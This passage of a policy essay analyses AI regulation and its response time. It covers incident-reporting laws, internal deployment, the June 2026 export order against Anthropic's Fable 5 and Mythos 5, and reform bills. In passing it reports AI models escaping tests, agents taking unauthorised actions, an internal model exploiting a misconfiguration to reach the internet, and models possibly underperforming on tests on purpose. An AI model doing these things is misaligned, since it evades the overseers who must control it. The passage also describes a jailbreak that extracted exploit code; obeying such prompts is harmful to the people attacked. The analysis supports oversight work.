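They also criticize both laws for assessing incidents one at a time. EU financial rules, by contrast, require banks to assess together any computer failures that share a cause.

Some of the definitions are also hard to apply. In the EU, a serious incident includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which a developer can't identify directly from its data. California's definition of catastrophic risk is easy to apply, but it covers only harm involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so it leaves out much serious harm. The financial rules set more moderate limits, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

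Finally, both laws are triggered by events, but some harms are continuous. If half a million people are in distress every week, a trigger based on the presence of harm is either always on or always off. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Nobody yet has the shared definitions or data needed to establish a normal rate.

The results of this small exercise are weaker evidence than the criticism of the laws. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the outcomes, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. It is also unclear how the Grok and ChatGPT cases passed a test that requires level 4, since they report that neither case reached that level in any single category of harm. The sample contained no ordinary, harmless malfunctions, so it can't show how many false alarms the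 criteria would cause. The finding that most triggers require harm doesn't depend on the ten cases, because anyone can check it in the statutes.

### Models in use before release

Many duties in these laws begin only at release, so they don't cover the preceding months of internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including versions trained to comply with any request. Companies may let these models read private code, change software and start training runs. If AI begins to speed up AI research dangerously, it will happen during this period, when no customer or journalist can notice.

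Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company is disputed. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads the Act as excluding models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts an exception for purely internal use, but not for models with systemic risk. Together, these readings suggest that the Act covers a powerful model that writes a company's everyday software, but perhaps not one still being tested.

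The summer's incidents fall into that gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the answer. The Commission can fairly reply that developers must give notice as soon as they know a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. A court may have to settle the question, possibly after the Commission tries to impose a fine.

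California's and New York's laws cover internal use more explicitly. Large developers in California must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule with the state. Kwon and Casper point out that the duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", which neither law defines, and that neither law provides for verification of the summaries. By comparison, American nuclear inspectors work on site at power plants and see the monitoring data as it comes in.

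### Institutes that can test but not act

Most other governments have even less power over developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions where no company trains the most advanced models. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas surveyed (risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reports), but only 22% of all the provisions were legally binding. None of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

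The prohibitions dealt with uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as with their capabilities. A government generally has to wait until somebody misuses a system before acting on a rule about use. Only a rule about capabilities could serve as a capability threshold.

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the testing bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. There are good reasons to keep testing separate from enforcement. Developers may give more access to testers who can't punish them, and scientists may prefer not to issue orders. But another body then needs the power to act and a duty to respond to the test results, and most of these governments have not created one.

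The survey is a working draft, and it counts each provision once, whether it is a vague guideline or a strict law. It also leaves out the United States and China, where developers train most of the leading models. Still, the institutes' lack of power matters because they do find problems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body and not a regulator, reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people 19 times in ten rounds of testing. If it saw the same behaviour in a model a week before release, it could warn the developer and the government, but it could not itself delay the release.

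## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market, although no US statute expressly lets it delay one. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict them because officials feared that hackers or foreign spies would misuse them. Nobody had reported an attack, and the government had not published what would trigger such a restriction. It acted far faster than any government in the earlier case histories.

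### A voluntary framework due in August

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before the release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days for two tasks. The first was to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models had crossed that threshold. The second was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026).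 The final order says that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

This had most of the parts of a trigger: an indicator, a threshold and a named official to decide whether the threshold had been crossed. But developers could decline to take part, and the agencies had until 1 August to finish it. Anthropic released its models 53 days before that deadline.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing.

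### The shutdown and the return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
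| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |

Most of the decisions came on 12 June. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that senior officials met that morning and then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

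The shutdown went further than the order, which restricted only foreign nationals, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the only way to comply immediately was to cut off everyone.

Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter that day didn't mention Fable 5, which stayed offline for another five days.

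### What Amazon found and what Anthropic disputed

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic disputed that the technique was dangerous, but not that it worked. When it gave the same tasks to less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence from the government and that no tester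 had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it does have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic shared the Amazon report with, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

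The government has published much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department makes such assessments at the same testing centre. If the centre did tell Anthropic that the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is still unclear why the department acted as if they weren't.

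### The government's case

Officials had better reasons for the order than the Amazon report alone suggests. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so the public version's safety depended on its safeguards. Amazon had got past one of them within two days. On 12 June nobody could be sure that the next jailbreak would be as harmless as Amazon's. At least five other companies had also called officials with concerns.

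The administration also says it tried persuasion first. According to Cai and Haslett, officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and hadn't been given the details (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had a fix within 18 days, which suggests that the demand for one was reasonable, but not that both models had to go offline in the meantime.

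The government was also worried about China. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when asked, but the episode damaged trust, and the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted an order that part of the government already wanted.

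### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users bore some of the burden of the settlement.

Anthropic made four broader commitments. It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will also report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Much of this resembles the framework that the executive order had described as voluntary, but Anthropic made these commitments while two of its products were under export controls.

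Anthropic also proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could discover it. With an agreed scale, both sides could have argued on 12 June about the jailbreak's score, and not only about each other's good faith. But on Anthropic's evidence, its own case would score low on the first criterion, so someone else should probably set the weights.

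### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, in a milder step, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, saying it had shared the participants' names with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the participation of about 20 companies, which is a stronger form of control than being told their names. The limits ended in early July. A White House official then denied that anyone had given OpenAI clearance, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions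 on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to DW.

The delay to GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks and disrupted far fewer people than the order against Anthropic's models, because no one had yet built a business on GPT-5.6. That is a good argument for intervening before release. But it is weak evidence of whether companies will cooperate voluntarily, since OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products in an evening.

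### Response time and lead time

The hypothetical regulator with a pre-authorised power needed seven months to confirm a warning, issue an order and get companies to comply, but in June 2026 all three steps took about a day.

The department could issue the order quickly because export rules let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, without making a new rule. Kessler told Congress that such a letter also doesn't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence decision involves. Anthropic could comply quickly because customers used both models over the internet and had no copies of the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter would have come too late.

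The lead time is much harder to state, because nobody had set a threshold or predicted when the harm would come. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. Anthropic had announced a model at that level in April, when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. The response took about two months from that announcement, and the government published no criteria in that time. Officials acted fast in June partly because they had left the decision until after the release. Axios reports that Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch and that nobody objected.

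A day may have been too short for the confirmation step. If other models already offered attackers everything in Amazon's report, removing Fable 5 prevented almost none of the possible loss, and the order fails the break-even test however likely the danger was. The order makes more sense as protection against worse jailbreaks that officials expected to follow, but they have published no evidence for that separate forecast. A regulator could quickly compare a handful of models on the same tasks before acting, but the government hasn't said whether it did so.

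### What the order cost

Because the department had stated no criteria, Anthropic couldn't know what would get the controls lifted. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The government later accepted much less. On 18 June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats had asked what the criteria were and whether the department had tested all comparable models against the same standard.

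The people who lost access included many who defend computer systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from allied countries, and that all the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators granted that the security concerns may have been real, but warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could be withdrawn without notice. They pointed out that shares in one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise in share price is weak evidence that customers switched, but the risk of losing access gives them a clear incentive to do so.

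Export law also fits this use badly, even though Congress wrote it for sensitive technology. It covers sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. It adds that the export bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, to restrict people of every foreign nationality.

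The government would probably answer that access can gradually turn into something close to a copy through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original model's answers to huge numbers of questions. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model through its answers is not enough to make access to the model a deemed export.

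No judge decided the question. TechSpot reports that Legion, a California company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June, claiming that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order lasted 18 days, long enough to seriously harm a small company before a court could rule.

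### What would have happened without the order

Nobody can observe what attackers would have done if Fable 5 had stayed online, so an absence of attacks would fit a successful precaution and a false alarm equally well. The model's return isn't a test either, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then. An attack using one of the models that stayed on sale would show that the danger was real, but also that withdrawing Fable 5 had not kept the ability from attackers.

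This single case shows that the American government can go from a warning to a measure in force within about a day if it already has a legal tool, one company controls every copy of the product, and that company obeys. It doesn't show how often such warnings are right or what would happen if a company went straight to court.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were also unusually bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence that the June order wasn't simply retaliation. But a published threshold would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss and protected officials as well as the company.

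### The unpublished framework

The administration said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not release the text. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told reporters, quoted in *Complaint* (2026) by the non-profit Protect Democracy. The group requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It argued that the government had shown the framework to a few AI companies while hiding it from Congress and the public, and that each new model release made the information more out of date.

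On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. One of the exemptions the government claimed for it covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August.

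Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The White House rejects the idea, and the executive order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure. For a company with a model at the level of Mythos, that threat makes the voluntary review close to a licensing requirement.

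The framework lacks the features that make licensing tolerable for applicants. The company that applied to sell thalidomide at least knew what it had to prove. An AI developer outside the favoured group can't read the framework, so it doesn't know what to test or whom to persuade. The secrecy could also hurt the government in court, because judges defer to an agency's predictions only when the agency has explained them.

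## Changes that would let AI regulators act in time

American officials acted within a day in June 2026, but they used a law meant for another purpose and published no criteria. Most reforms proposed since are meant to allow similar speed under rules that companies can read beforehand. They address different causes of delay: officials may hear of a danger late, have no authority to act on it, rely on an outdated threshold, or lack the staff and practice to carry out a decision.

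The main proposals appeared within three weeks of one another. On 18 November Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, released recommendations for new safety laws, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). On 30 November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation. On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would toughen SB 53, and state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit how fast the largest companies can do AI research.

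| Proposal | How officials would learn of a danger | What they could do, or what would happen by default | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's recommendations | Independent tests at every stage, wider incident reports | Emergency shutdown, a cap on self-improving AI | Advice to lawmakers |
| Amodei's principles | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside companies | Block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | An essay, though Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait |
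| AB 1 | Evaluators assigned by the state, incident reports within 24 hours | Emergency orders | A bill |
| SB 27 | Monthly reports on the use of computing power | A cap on research computing and a delay before new models can do AI research | A bill, with the size of the cap and the delay still blank |

All four respond to the fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs its own successor, and so on.

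### Seeing a danger sooner

California now learns about most models when they are released or after something goes wrong. AB 1 would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The governor's recommendations would add independent testing during training.

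AB 1 would also speed up incident reports. SB 53 allows developers 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), and AB 1 would cut these deadlines to 24 hours and one hour. AB 1's wider definition of an incident probably matters more than the 14 days saved. Bauer-Kahan points out that it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, so the public knows about them largely because companies chose to disclose them.

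Requiring companies to notify officials before training a model would give officials even more time. The EU already requires this for the largest models. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposed California ballot measure that would require companies to notify a commission of planned expansions in capability, which the commission could delay in limited circumstances. A notice can describe only a plan, and nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, which is a good reason not to restrict a model based on a notice alone. But a notice takes little effort, and it gives testers time to recruit volunteers and prepare their tests while the model is still in training.

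Evaluators who work inside a company could see results before the company decides what to report. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's third principle calls for evaluators with "employee-like access". METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders such access, and American nuclear inspectors have had similar access for decades. Evaluators would also have plenty to see during training. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) cites this case in support of mandatory security requirements.

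Evaluators may come to depend on the companies they evaluate. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, recalls that banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. AB 1 partly addresses this by having the state assign evaluators, so a company couldn't choose a lenient one. Friendships and the prospect of future jobs could still influence the evaluators. Someone also has to act on a problem in time once it has been found, which the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed doesn't always happen.

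SB 27 would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the research limits start, and that the regulator would have no power to audit before then. In the meantime, officials would have to enforce the limits using the companies' own figures, and the bill lets each company choose how to count its operations.

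### Deciding sooner

A regulator that already has the power to act can skip the slowest step in the earlier examples, making a new rule or passing a statute. AB 1 would let the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, issue emergency orders that could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The governor's report recommends a similar power and a requirement that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models.

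The June order is good evidence that such a power works quickly, but it gives little reason to expect officials to use it well. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* treats abuse by the state as a central risk of its own proposal, because officials could use safety powers to spy on companies' capabilities or punish companies out of political favour. Refusing the power would not remove that risk, since the government has already shown that it can use export law instead. A specific statute could at least define what the power is for and penalise officials who use it for anything else.

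A default saves even more time, because it takes effect without an official deciding anything. Under Amodei's waiting period, for example, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Nobody would first have to prove that the model was dangerous. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

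A waiting period may not slow AI development by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days. Researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay with the 14-day wait and 2.1 with the 60-day wait, so the returns seem to diminish. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but even at 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days, roughly double the longest wait in Amodei's range.

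For a regulator, the wait also guarantees two or three months in which evaluators can test a finished model before the company relies on it for research. That is enough time to confirm a warning and issue an order, if someone has the power to issue one. Otherwise, the company can go ahead on day 61 or 91 whatever the tests found. The 60-day limit in the American drug law of 1938 had the same weakness.

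SB 27 would write a similar wait into law. From 1 April 2027, a very large developer could not use a new model above 10^25 FLOP for advanced AI research until a set period had passed, though it could test the model, continue training it and sell access to it during that time. The rule would apply only to developers that had trained at least one such model and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill is aimed at five companies.

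Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, but their main worry is the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP. A company might do its research with a new, smaller model that is better than the older, larger ones it is allowed to use. How serious this is depends on how fast efficiency improves. At the sixfold annual rate mentioned earlier, a new model just below the limit would match one that took about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP three months ago or 3.8 × 10^25 nine months ago. That gap is fairly narrow, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year, which would raise the nine-month figure to about 2 × 10^26. Removing the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, would mean regulators don't have to guess the rate.

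The bill's other default is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into frontier AI research. The cap would have a more immediate effect than the wait. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research and the cap is 30%. The company must halve its research computing at once, and it can sell the spare capacity to customers. But if its stock of chips doubles over the following year, 30% of the new total will equal 60% of the old one. The fixed cap therefore offsets only one doubling of computing power, and the state would have to keep lowering it to hold research back for longer.

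Both dates may be too late. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (2026) that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January, which leaves less than three months to pass SB 27 before its limits are due to begin in April. California statutes normally take effect the following January, so an April start would need an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in each house. One of the forecasters behind the analysis of SB 27 gives even odds that AI will outperform human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect this later that year. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

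### Keeping thresholds current

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date, and under SB 53 only the legislature can change it. A statute can instead let an agency update the threshold. In 2024, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments to SB 1047 that would have let a state body redefine which models the law covered from 2027. Under SB 27, the emergency office would adjust the research caps every quarter, Focal News reports. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a compute threshold has to fall by about 36% each quarter to keep covering equally capable models.

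Giving officials this power makes the law less predictable, because a company could plan a model as exempt and find that it was covered by the time training finished. Officials also may not use the power. The European Commission could have changed its 10^25 figure but left it alone. A formula might meet both objections. The legislature could make the threshold fall each quarter in line with a published estimate of efficiency gains, unless the agency gave reasons to stop it. Companies could then predict the change, and the threshold would no longer go out of date if officials did nothing.

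A trigger that uses several indicators depends less on any one of them. Suppose three indicators each detect 70% of dangerous models and falsely flag 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors.

| Rule for acting | Dangerous models detected | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 97% | 27% |
| At least two of the three | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

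Requiring two of the three indicators is better in both respects than relying on one. The real gain would be smaller, because the errors of AI indicators are not independent. A model that can detect when it is being tested might deliberately do badly on every capability test. Combining test results with a different kind of indicator, such as the amount of research already done by AI inside the company, would help more than adding another test.

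The most detailed proposal of this kind is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which adapts the Basel III bank rules. It covers models that companies use internally. The first of its three measures estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are rated from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with 10^26 FLOP of effective training compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 scores 10^25. If the company then gives it unrestricted use of tools and connects it to many more systems, autonomy might rise to 1 and reach to 0.6. The score would rise sixfold, but a compute threshold would not detect the change because the model has had no further training.

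The second measure counts hours of testing by people who try to make the model misbehave. Hours count for more if the testers are independent or have full access. An hour with access to the model's weights might count five times as much as an hour with ordinary customer access. The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with high potential for damage, little testing or inconsistent behaviour would need larger buffers, such as stronger isolation from networks, limits on its tools, slower deployment and more audits.

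These requirements would tighten across the industry during a surge in capability. The signal would combine how fast compute at risk is changing at the leading companies, how fast their scores on standard tests are changing, and whether any of them has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. A public body would have to respond openly to the signal but could decide how much to tighten the requirements. Because the signal measures past changes, a failed test for a dangerous capability could also be enough on its own to tighten the controls.

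The proposal scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If every leading company's models became more autonomous together, the best would still score 1 and the main signal would hardly change, so regulators would have to rely on the other inputs to detect the surge. An absolute scale, such as how long a model can work without supervision, would probably be better.

Authorities with the same freedom over the bank buffer mostly left it at zero, which suggests a different problem. The AI version could have a minimum that applies unless officials publish a reason for waiving it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also concedes that AI capability can't be audited like a balance sheet, and that no central bank could step in if the buffers failed. It therefore proposes testing the measures in a voluntary pilot first. That is sensible, though a surge may not leave enough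 time for a pilot.

### Being able to act

An agency with a current threshold and full legal authority still needs people who know what to do. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to prepare without predicting which crisis will come. They start with scenarios from four classes of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. They choose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, using eight combinations of basic features in each class. They then list capabilities a government might need, such as containing a model already in use or mobilising institutions, and assess whether each would be applicable, usable in time and necessary in each scenario.

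A small team tried this on 13 of 65 government capabilities. In the vast majority of cases, the team judged that the government couldn't use the capability in time without preparing beforehand. Existing institutions seemed better placed to handle biological and cyber attacks than loss of control, and some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities. If all 12 are necessary, failing at any one of them could ruin the response. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 54% of the time.

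The pilot is a demonstration of the method, and the researchers supplied all the ratings themselves, at most two per capability. Its most useful result is that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the strategies the team tried, so a government could start on those without first agreeing which danger is most likely. But coordination rarely ended a crisis by itself. When the team counted only capabilities that could stop the harm, containing deployed models ranked first, and it was decisive in only 32% of scenarios.

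Organisations should also settle in advance who does what. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans for a set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would test whether they worked. Nuclear safety and public health already have common incident scales and duties to notify, so officials in different organisations don't have to agree on terms during an emergency.

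Companies have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a precise promise limits what they can do when a competitor is close behind. Mengesha suggests making good plans a condition for government contracts or access to public computing power, and having companies post a bond that they forfeit if they fail to act. These incentives would work better for companies than for government agencies, which may be just as unprepared.

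Staffing may be the hardest problem to fix quickly. Lorica expects governments to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. Ziosi wrote the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* with 12 others, and one of the authors has since joined California's emergency office and another has joined Anthropic, which suggests how small the field is. Private testing firms could add capacity. Lorica's preferred model is Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail.

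Governments may lose some of their capacity to act if they don't preserve it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that a government wanting to halt dangerous training in a few years would need to find the chips, monitor what they were doing and persuade rival countries that it was complying. A few factories now make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Halting training would become much harder if chips spread to many small or secret sites.

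Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, six would be difficult to reverse, and four would be reversible. Most of the reversible ones are political, such as companies' influence or a country's refusal to accept inspections. The nearly irreversible ones include better training methods and the existence of a dangerous model. A model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so controlling it after training is much harder than preventing the training.

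This applies the option-value argument to the regulator's own powers. Tracking chip sales now does not commit any government to a halt, but without it a later government may not be able to order one. A critic could reply that governments tend to use the powers they build, and that a system for monitoring every large data centre would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Barnett's case is stronger for recording who owns large numbers of chips than for detailed surveillance of what the chips are doing, which reveals far more and is easier to add later if the government knows where the chips are.

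### Limiting the cost of mistakes

A regulator that acts sooner will be wrong more often, so most of the proposals need a way to make mistakes less damaging. The simplest is to begin with mild measures. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has called for graduated safeguards on AI that does AI research. After a first warning, a regulator could require a company to keep better logs and isolate a model from the internet. After a second, it could limit the model's use, and it could stop the model's training only on strong evidence. This graduated approach follows from the break-even calculation.

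Orders should also expire. If an official has to renew an order after 60 days with fresh evidence, an order based on a false alarm will lapse by itself. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* applies the same idea to the whole system, which would end unless the legislature voted to renew it. That is riskier, because a deadlocked legislature could let the statute lapse and leave the regulator without powers, even if nobody had decided that the danger had passed. A mistaken order affects only one company for a few weeks. Short expiry dates therefore make more sense for orders than for the laws that authorise them.

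Quick appeals protect companies, but they create a risk if a judge suspends an order before hearing the evidence. A statute could require a hearing within days and keep the order in force until then, except for measures that can't be undone. An order to stop using a model for a week would stay in force because it is reversible, but an order to delete the model's weights should wait for the court.

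Published criteria would have prevented much of the confusion in June. But they also make it easier for a company to train a model that stays just below the limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests including private tests in any measure of capability. A regulator could publish what a test measures, the threshold score and the consequences of reaching it, while keeping the questions secret.

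Lifland and colleagues' most ambitious proposal would replace proxies such as compute caps with a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the law might require it to stay below a 1% chance per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Unlike a compute cap, this would reward a company for finding safer methods. But 1% a month adds up to more than 11% over a year, and no assessor could measure such a probability well enough to defend it in court. Lifland and colleagues put this option last because it needs the most preparation and leaves the most room for incompetence or bad faith.

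### The opposition

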